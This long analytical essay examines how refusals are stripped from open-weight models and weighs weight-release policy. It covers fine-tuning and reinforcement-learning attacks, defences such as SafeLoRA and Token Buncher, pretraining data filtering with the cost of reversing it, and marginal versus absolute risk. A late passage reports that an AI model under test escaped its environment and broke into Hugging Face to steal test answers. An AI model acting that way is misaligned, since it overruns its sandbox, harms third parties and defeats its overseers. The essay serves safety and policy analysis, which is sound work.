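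The other test, of SafeLoRA, supports this explanation less well. SafeLoRA repairs a fine-tuned model by removing changes that lead away from safe behaviour. At its stronger setting, it lowered the average harmfulness score, which runs from 1 to 5, by 1.69 after supervised fine-tuning and by 1.63 after reinforcement learning. The 0.06-point difference is too small to mean much. Someone attacking an open-weight model also would not run SafeLoRA on the result.

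Two defences from 2025 target reinforcement learning directly. Token Buncher, by Feng and colleagues, lowers the entropy of a model's answers to harmful requests to limit the size of each update. The limit is proportional to the square root of the entropy, so reducing the entropy by a factor of 100 reduces the limit only by a factor of 10.

Making compliant answers rarer also delays the attack. If a defence reduces the chance of a compliant answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a batch of 512 answers has a 5% chance of including at least one, and the attacker will need about 10,000 answers on average to find the first. A small model can generate that many fairly cheaply, but at 1 in a million the search would become expensive.

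Wenjun Cao proposed the other defence, reward neutralisation. As its name suggests, it is meant to stop the attacker's reward from changing the model, as happens when all of a model's answers earn the same reward. Cao used reinforcement learning in only two areas of harm, according to Liu and colleagues, so it is unclear how widely the method applies.

Defences that limit exploration leave a model open to supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on exploration. A developer would need to defend against reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and directional ablation. Liu's team suggests building safety limits into the reward or controlling how the model explores, but a developer can enforce such limits only on training it runs itself, because an attacker with the public weights chooses the reward.

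### Whether any safeguard can be permanent

The claim that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard rests partly on a simple argument. An attacker who has the weights, and enough data and computing power, could overwrite all of them and in effect train a new model. Removing a safeguard therefore can't cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch. The argument holds for any defence, but the limit is so high that removal could cost fifty dollars or five million and still fall below it.

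Zloczower and colleagues argue that each of the fifteen defences they examined relies on narrow assumptions about what an attacker will do. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights or activations, and others against a short simulated attack. RepNoise removes information that the model holds when the developer applies the defence, and SEAM relies on a link between harmful and harmless abilities that further training can break. Nothing maintains these protections after release. A developer can simulate longer attacks before release, but an attacker can then train for even longer.

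This is a good explanation of why existing defences wear off, but it does not prove that every possible defence would. The SpecDef paper comes closest to such a proof. Its theorems cover methods that slow training by increasing the curvature of the loss, and they depend on technical assumptions about the network and its data. A knowledgeable attacker can always restore normal training against these methods, using resources that grow in proportion to the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a lasting defence would have to do something other than control the speed of training.

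Nobody has proved that any of these defences forces a skilled attacker to do a large amount of work. The RepNoise paper includes a theorem that links removing information to a lower chance of reaching a harmful model, but the theorem relies on approximations and doesn't guarantee any minimum number of steps. SpecDef provably slows the usual training algorithms, but only if the attacker doesn't adapt to it.

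The remaining evidence is experimental, and most of it comes from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Several research groups found that fine-tuning could usually make a defended model harmful within a few thousand steps, and often within a hundred, if the model was still generally capable. Casper and colleagues leave open whether defences could do better if developers applied them for longer, started during pretraining or trained against a wider range of attacks. They also consider it possible that no method applied after pretraining can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

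### What a delay is worth

A costly delay could still be useful, depending on what else the attacker could do. The gain from a defence is roughly

the smaller of (cost of attacking the defended model, cost of the best alternative) − cost of attacking the undefended model

Suppose removing a model's refusals costs 20 dollars without a defence and 2,000 with one. If another open-weight model is just as capable and its refusals can be removed for 20 dollars, the attacker will use that one and the defence makes no difference. If the defended model is far more capable than the others, the defence adds 1,980 dollars to the attacker's cost, but only until someone pays it and publishes the modified model for others to download.

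Rosati and colleagues expect a large training cost to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a government that wants help with a weapon. They see more promise in using training that resists fine-tuning for safety, which includes preventing accidents, than for security, which assumes a determined attacker.

CRL, one of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested, made no difference to average harmfulness after malicious attacks, which was 0.85 with or without it. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the defended model averaged 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35. Many more people adapt models for ordinary purposes than try to remove refusals, so a defence that fails against attackers could still keep some ordinary users from accidentally weakening a model's refusals.

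Developers may also have a legal reason to try. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that tort law, which governs civil liability for harm, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. If people can easily adapt a model to cause serious harm, its developer may have failed in that duty. An imperfect defence that has few drawbacks might count as a reasonable precaution, though one that removes more than half of the model's measured ability is harder to justify.

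A defence can also make the developer's own pre-release tests misleading. If the model resists the standard attack for the first few hundred steps, a short test will show little danger, and the developer may publish a model whose safeguards someone else can remove with an afternoon of training. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and ability throughout a long attack and running the same attack on an undefended copy. They also borrow a check from research on image classifiers and similar systems, in which testers double the length of an attack and treat the original test as too short if the success rate is still rising.

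## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Defences that a developer adds after pretraining usually leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, where further training can recover it. A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it.

Filtering limits what a compliance reward can achieve, because the reward makes a model answer but doesn't teach it any facts. If training raises compliance with dangerous requests from 1% to 100%, and 60% of the model's answers are correct when it complies, the attacker gets correct answers to 60% of requests instead of 0.6%. If the model never learned the subject and only 5% of its answers are correct, the same training gets the attacker correct answers to only 5% of requests, along with many confident errors.

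An attacker who wants the model to use material that was filtered out of its training data has to teach it that material or supply it in the prompt. The model may also be able to work some of it out from related knowledge.

### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter that removes knowledge related to biological weapons from training data. Several leading developers had already mentioned filtering, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how they removed it and how they checked the result.

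The filter starts with a word search, which takes little compute. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, can then assess the rest. It is meant to keep a notice telling people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but remove instructions for making a pathogen.

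The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost roughly $14,000 at $5 per processor-hour. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

A filter can remove harmless documents or miss dangerous ones. Two measures describe these errors:

precision = dangerous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

recall = dangerous documents removed ÷ all dangerous documents

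Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 dangerous ones. A broad filter that removes 84,000 documents, including 990 of the dangerous ones, has a recall of 99% but a precision of 1.2%. A narrower filter that removes 2,000 documents, including 900 of the dangerous ones, has a precision of 45%. It removes far less harmless text, but it leaves 100 dangerous documents in the collection instead of 10.

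O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded the 8.4% of pretraining documents that the word search flagged. In the final stage of pretraining, which used more specialised text, the word search flagged 9.4% of documents, nearly half of which the classifier would have kept.

Filtering is harder at the scale of the internet, where documents come in many languages and whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a filter's faults only at the end of a long training run and may then have to start again.

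A filter can also remove parts of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Hiding individual medical tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

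### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the data. The models had the same design and amount of training, so differences in their knowledge should come from the data.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to biological threats but harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

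The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models' scores could improve, but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the method that disrupts a model's activations on a chosen subject.

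In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with further training. That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The 305 million tokens amounted to less than 0.06% of the pretraining total, so an attacker with more text could continue training for much longer.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost an attacker who already had the data about 50 dollars. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars, but the run they priced did not restore the unfiltered model's performance. Full recovery would cost more, and nobody has measured how much.

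Supplying the information in the prompt was easier still. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This training slowed the fine-tuning attacks slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

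### Why the gpt-oss result was different

OpenAI screened the pretraining data for gpt-oss with a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards that it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half.

To see whether the filtering had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had trained without the same filtering. The two models performed similarly on general tests, such as graduate-level science questions and competition maths. The researchers gave both models the same anti-refusal training and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

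The strictness of the filters probably explains much of the difference between this result and that of *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that contained enough suspicious terms, whereas halving the dataset in the example of a million documents would leave 500 dangerous ones. A model that reads about a fact in 100 documents instead of 200 will probably still learn it.

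Scale may also matter. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and OpenAI trained it on trillions of tokens. Even after filtering, its training data may have contained more biology than the data for O'Brien's unfiltered model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

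O'Brien's tests mostly measured factual recall in models that differed mainly in their training data. OpenAI instead compared two separately developed models that reason at length before answering, so they may have been able to work out some of what they had not read. There was no unfiltered gpt-oss to compare with, so other differences between the two models could have hidden a modest effect of filtering.

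*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that removing nearly all the text on a narrow subject can keep a small model from learning it and make the subject slower to teach later. The gpt-oss comparison suggests that halving the data achieves little. It doesn't show that strict filtering would fail on a large model, and it provides little evidence about OpenAI's separate hazard filter because it examined the effect of halving the data, not of that filter.

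Wallace and colleagues also draw the more reassuring conclusion that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since twice as much biology made so little difference to o4-mini. That is plausible for general biology, but less so for the hazardous material that OpenAI filtered out.

### Models of genes and proteins

Some of the best evidence on reversing a filter comes from biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers often publish the weights. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

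Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced the BioRiskEval tests to check whether such exclusions last. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viruses from one genus, a group of closely related species, but held back one species. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 processor-hours, the model predicted the held-back species' sequences about as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind it had seen in pretraining.

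The model generalised much less well to more distant relatives. When the researchers held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps of training on the rest of its family reduced the model's uncertainty by only about 20% in one case. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Evo 2 needed more fine-tuning to predict how mutations affect a virus. A score of 1 on this test means the model ranks mutations exactly as laboratory experiments do. Fine-tuning for 28.9 processor-hours, or about 145 dollars at five dollars an hour, raised Evo 2's average score from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of an unfiltered protein model, though both scores are low. Evo 2 seems to have had some of this ability already, because a simple probe trained on its activations matched the unfiltered model without any fine-tuning.

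Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, made such a comparison by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of the effects of viral mutations improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did. For non-viral proteins, they improved 99% as much.

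Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost between 47 and 79 dollars for the largest model. On the same assumptions, it would cost about 15 dollars for a model with 650 million parameters and just over a dollar for one with 150 million. The cost rises with model size, but it would have to be far higher to stop a serious attacker. These estimates exclude the work of finding the data, though most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

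An attacker can recover some of the ability without the missing sequences. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its performance on viral proteins rose by 63% of the original gap between it and the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

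These tests measure how quickly a model can recover a specialised ability when an attacker has the relevant data, not whether someone could create a dangerous virus. Recovery may be easier for sequences than for laboratory procedures, which involve many kinds of knowledge and are harder to collect examples of.

### Whether filtering works better at larger scale

Experiments with small language models suggest that filtering has a larger effect as models grow. Rathi and Radford measured this effect by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing medical documents was equivalent to dividing the computing power by about 30, while removing medical tokens was equivalent to dividing it by more than 7,000.

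In these experiments, training data grew in proportion to model size, so computing power grew with the square of model size. By that rule, the document-filtered model was roughly as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model was roughly as good as an unfiltered one with about 20 million.

A filter with a larger initial effect isn't necessarily harder to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text they had to fine-tune a filtered model on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested active suppression, in which every 50 ordinary pretraining steps were followed by one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents.

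| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 160,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 180,000 tokens | 470,000 tokens |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 180,000 tokens | 1,580,000 tokens |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens | 2,090,000 tokens |

With document filtering alone, the amount of text needed to recover the filtered knowledge did not increase with model size. Suppression raised that amount about 20-fold in the largest model, with little effect on general ability, but the resulting two million tokens is still only about as much text as a shelf of novels.

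These figures look far worse for filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million tokens were not enough. Differences in what was measured may explain much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed models stayed behind those with document filtering alone, but by the end they did no worse than the token-filtered models.

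### Cybersecurity

Filtering is hardest where harmful and useful skills overlap. A programmer has to understand a software flaw to fix it, and much of that understanding also helps an attacker exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

The largest public test so far is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around three trillion parameters that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but tried to keep general coding skills.

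On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks and a similar unfiltered version solved 90.5%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The new model's other improvements raised the score by several times as much as filtering lowered it.

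The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the model on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new networks and was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Moonshot's filter may have been too loose, or general programming skill may be enough for most of these tasks. The two scores aren't enough to tell which. Either way, restoring the missing training would gain an attacker roughly ten percentage points on this test, and the attacker could already do a great deal without it.

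### Search tools and reasoning

A model that can search the web can use information it hasn't memorised. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) thought this would give attackers limited help, since a person who can find dangerous information can also read it without a model.

O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind and now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models. In a post on the forum *LessWrong*, he worries that *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and writes that he was thinking too much about chatbots. Although he can program, he still benefits enormously from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. An attacker who has the right papers could likewise benefit from an agent that reads them and carries out part of the work.

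A developer that tests a filtered model without a browser could therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI had already found that browsing substantially improves models' scores on tests of biological risk, so Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse better.

A capable model might also reconstruct knowledge that a filter removed. One reader of O'Brien's original summary objected that a model could derive dangerous instructions from ordinary physics and chemistry. Preventing that would mean removing so much general knowledge or reasoning ability that the model would lose much of its value. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and had no training in long reasoning, so their results don't show whether a more capable model could do this. The objection will become more serious as models get better at solving unfamiliar problems.

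### Willingness to comply

Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole field of science can produce fairly durable safeguards, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or whether a model refuses harmful requests, does not. Compliance is one such tendency, which a model can learn from ordinary helpful conversations and then apply to harmful requests.

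Developers can combine filtering with refusal training. In medicine, Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models generalised from refusal training better than an unfiltered model did. Filtering could still make refusals harder to teach in other subjects, because a model may need to understand a subject to recognise a dangerous question about it. Some studies of toxic text found a problem of this kind. An attacker can also train the refusals away. The resulting model would know less about the filtered subject, but would still help with harms that require little specialist knowledge, such as fraud or harassment.

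## What removable refusals mean for releasing weights

The argument for judging an open-weight model by its modified versions has four steps.

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
2. The developer can't take the weights back after release.
3. Releasing a model therefore means releasing a version of it that refuses nothing.
4. The decision to release should therefore depend on what that version can do.

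Strong evidence shows that refusals can be removed cheaply and that releasing weights is irreversible, though both claims need some qualification. There is more room for dispute about what a developer should conclude from them.

### Cheap to strip, expensive to run

Removing a large model's refusals may cost little, but running the model afterwards takes expensive servers. Someone planning a crime alone may have to use a smaller model, unless a group with enough hardware hosts the large model with its refusals removed for others to use.

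Developers make such hosting easier when they publish their own software. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights along with parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale.

Developers might also learn to make refusals hard to remove, and then the argument would fail for their models. But outside testers have broken most of the defences published so far, so a developer who wants to rely on one should first show that it withstands a long and varied attack.

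### What a recall would achieve

The fact that a release can't be undone may matter less than it seems, because models are soon outdated. By the time a developer regrets a release, people may have switched to a better model. Casper and colleagues also accept that a model becomes much less accessible once companies stop offering it as a service, even though existing copies remain.

A model becomes obsolete for an attacker only when a more capable alternative appears. If the attacker wants a model with no refusals and no monitoring, that alternative will usually be another open-weight model. The old release then adds less danger because attackers have a more dangerous one to use. If a developer withdraws a model, the people who keep copies are likely to include those with the strongest reasons to want it, and they can improve it with methods that did not exist when the developer tested it.

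Deploying a closed model isn't perfectly reversible either, since thieves can copy the weights and users can find jailbreaks, but the company can at least block a jailbreak once it finds one.

### The typical user and the worst one

Most people who download a model never try to remove its refusals. Whether it is fair to judge the release by the few who do depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm.

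Suppose 10,000 people want a model's help with fraud, and 9,000 of them will use whichever copy is easiest to find. If that copy refuses, it stops 90% of the attempts. Suppose also that ten groups want help with a biological weapon, and all ten will find and use a copy with the refusals removed. The refusals stop none of them, even though the released model is the same in both cases.

Developers should therefore judge the modified version when a few determined people could cause a disaster. For common crimes that each do less damage, the unmodified model's behaviour matters too, and developers should report how both versions behave.

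### From ability to a decision

How much harm a model causes depends on more than its abilities, because an attacker may lack materials or be caught. Releasing a model also has benefits. Someone could therefore accept that a developer who releases a model is in effect releasing the modified version, and still favour releasing a fairly dangerous one.

Ability tests are also better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how, given this limitation, anyone can know when the risks of an open release are too high.

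These are reasons to consider more than test scores and to leave a margin for error, but not to go back to refusal rates, which are an even poorer guide to what an attacker could do. A developer needs to know roughly what the modified model can do before weighing that ability against the benefits of release.

### What refusals still do

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them. These users can't change the weights, so they get whatever refusals the host has kept. The host can also add filters and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can.

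Developers have some influence over large hosts through their licences. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model. But a business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have taken in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months. Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to keep the refusals. The published licence contains no such condition, only a general requirement to obey the law, and internal use needs no separate agreement.

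Refusals also stop casual misuse. A person who asks for something harmful on impulse, or a teenager curious about drugs, may give up when the model declines. Models with their refusals removed are easy to download, but a user still has to know they exist, choose one and find a way to run it, and even that small effort can deter people who aren't very committed.

The model's default behaviour also matters to companies that build products on it. A firm that makes a homework assistant would rather start with a model that declines to discuss suicide methods than add that protection itself. Its customers benefit from the original safety training even though the firm could have removed it.

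These benefits depend on the released model refusing harmful requests, and some models do not. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was hosting it and had not yet published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are ways of turning a software flaw into an attack. An attacker seeking exploits would therefore have had few refusals to remove.

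### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Developers can judge a modified model by its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to that from existing models and tools. They can also judge it by its absolute risk, which depends on the model's abilities regardless of what else is available.

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, is the natural measure for a single release decision. If five equally capable models are already public, withholding a sixth would protect almost nobody and would deprive people of its benefits.

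This standard is weak when many developers apply it in turn. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40% on a test of some dangerous ability, and each of the next ten releases scores three points higher than the last.

| Release | Score | Gain over previous release | Gain over starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 52% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 7 | 61% | 3 points | 21 points |
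| 10 | 70% | 3 points | 30 points |

Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but together they have added 30 points. If the ability becomes seriously dangerous at 60%, the seventh release crosses that threshold with the same small increase as the others. A test with a four-point margin of error might not detect the individual increases.

Wallace and colleagues found little marginal risk from gpt-oss, but they recommended that developers consider absolute risk too. They warned that a series of releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements". If every developer relied only on the marginal-risk reasoning that supported the release of gpt-oss, they could justify releasing models at any level of danger that the field reached slowly enough.

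A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology already uses one, the tools available in 2021, which later open-weight releases don't change. A developer could use marginal risk to choose between releases below the threshold, and withhold any model above the threshold unless attackers could not remove its safeguards.

A developer that followed an absolute limit would lose users if its competitors kept releasing models above the threshold, and attackers could use a competitor's model instead. The limit therefore works much better if the main developers share it, whereas any company can apply the marginal standard by itself.

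### Choosing the right comparison

An estimate of marginal risk also depends on which existing models the developer compares against. The tests of Kimi K3 show how much this choice can matter.

One of them simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The institutes estimate that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

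By this comparison, Kimi K3 seems to have added nothing to what AI could already do. But UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their external safeguards off, and the public versions have them on. An ordinary attacker therefore could not use those models as the institutes did, although a jailbreak might have given the attacker some of the same ability.

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is a better comparison because it was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June 2026. It reached step 11 in the network test and scored 24% on ExploitBench, against 32% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was a noticeable advance over the models people could already download.

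The institutes describe these results as preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it contained a deliberate route for an attacker to follow. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, later matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. Open-weight models therefore don't always advance in small steps, and in this case a marginal standard would have had a larger one to detect. The comparison with closed models may also become less reassuring as the gap narrows. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the best results of any model on some search and browsing tasks when it came out in January 2026.

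### The case for open release

Defenders of open models argue that the freedom attackers exploit also produces the benefits of open release. Casper and colleagues, who include both critics and supporters of open release, cite Kapoor and colleagues (2024) among the works that link open weights to wider research and less concentrated power. If only a few companies control the best models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and judgement.

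Another argument for releasing weights is that broad access improves collective defence, because more researchers can examine a model and find its weaknesses. This applies most clearly to faults that someone can repair. If researchers discover that an open-weight model helps with a dangerous task, they can warn people and improve the next version, but they can't correct the copies already in use.

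Supporters gained an example in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's security team wanted to use AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

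The team first tried leading closed models through their commercial services. It had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and the model helped it finish in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

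In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other organisations to prepare for emergencies by choosing a capable model they can run themselves.

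Hugging Face's business depends partly on open models, but the problem it describes is real. Defenders and attackers often need help with the same material, so a model can't distinguish them by the request alone. A closed provider could partly solve this by approving security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company, and a firm that hadn't applied before an attack might have to wait for approval.

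The incident supports releasing open weights more clearly than it supports removing refusals. Hugging Face does not mention modifying GLM-5.2, so the released version apparently did not refuse the work. The incident also does not show that defenders need the most capable open model that anyone could release.

Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI later acknowledged responsibility for the attack. It had been testing two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to Willison, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards for a cybersecurity test, and the AI escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

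No open-weight model was involved on the attacking side, so the incident is not evidence that closed development prevents serious accidents. It also shows that the testing this argument requires can be dangerous. A developer that removes a model's safeguards to measure what an attacker could do must be able to contain that model, and this becomes harder as models get better at acting without supervision.

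### Misuse so far

The clearest harm from modified open-weight models comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that identified text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

A release decision based only on catastrophic risk would leave out abuse imagery, a serious harm that tests for catastrophic abilities would miss. An image generator could do great damage through thousands of separate crimes while staying far below the scale of disaster that OpenAI's framework covers.

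Evidence from cyberattacks is more recent and harder to interpret. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) writes that the agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to closed models.

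Much of the hacking software came from red-teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. The software lets AI agents search thoroughly, learn from failed attempts and keep going for as long as the attacker wants. The software attracting the most attention was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

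The NCSC's report shows that open models are part of a real increase in attacks, but not how large a part, because the agency does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. It also does not say whether attackers had removed any refusals, though the tests of Kimi K3 suggest they may not have needed to.

AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper without making new kinds possible. The NCSC found nothing new about the weaknesses attackers exploited, and believes good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, though the agency warns that future software may be stealthier. A test that measures only whether a model can do something new would miss the harm from attackers carrying out familiar attacks more cheaply and persistently.

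### Testing and official rules in 2026

OpenAI's tests of a modified gpt-oss set a precedent in 2025, but government testing of Kimi K3 a year later did not go as far. Moonshot began offering the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes' assessment, published on 23 July, covers only cybersecurity and reports results only for the hosted model.

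UK AISI and CAISI say that how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more tasks and a wider range of skills for other models. The model attempted the tasks despite its safeguards, so refusals probably hid little of its ability in these tests. But the results can't show how much the model would improve with further training, or what it would do in biology if someone removed its refusals.

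Outsiders also know little about how the developer tested the model. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the collection, labelling and properties of its testing data as undisclosed.

Better reporting would help the companies and individuals who adapt a model after its release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card with an entry for how much effort it takes to bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would also record whether they repeated safety tests after changes such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. But the card treats numerical safety results as optional. An entry that describes the effort as "moderate" would mean little without the cost of the attack, the method used and the abilities the model kept afterward.

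Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks commit to safeguards that are robust enough for the planned release under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risks. Nobody has yet built refusals that reliably survive fine-tuning, so a developer of a very capable open-weight model would find it hard to meet this commitment with refusals alone. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that something else keeps the risk acceptable.

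The United States has taken a narrower approach. An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing leading models before release, with classified tests of advanced cyber abilities. Early access is especially useful for open-weight models, because it is too late to fix problems found after release. But reviewers who test only the finished model, with its refusals in place, could miss abilities that an attacker would get by removing those refusals. A voluntary American framework may also have little influence over Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

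### Options between full release and none

Staged access lets a developer delay publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone. The developer might first offer the model as a hosted service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if neither stage reveals a serious problem. Casper and colleagues see this as a way to watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while that is still possible.

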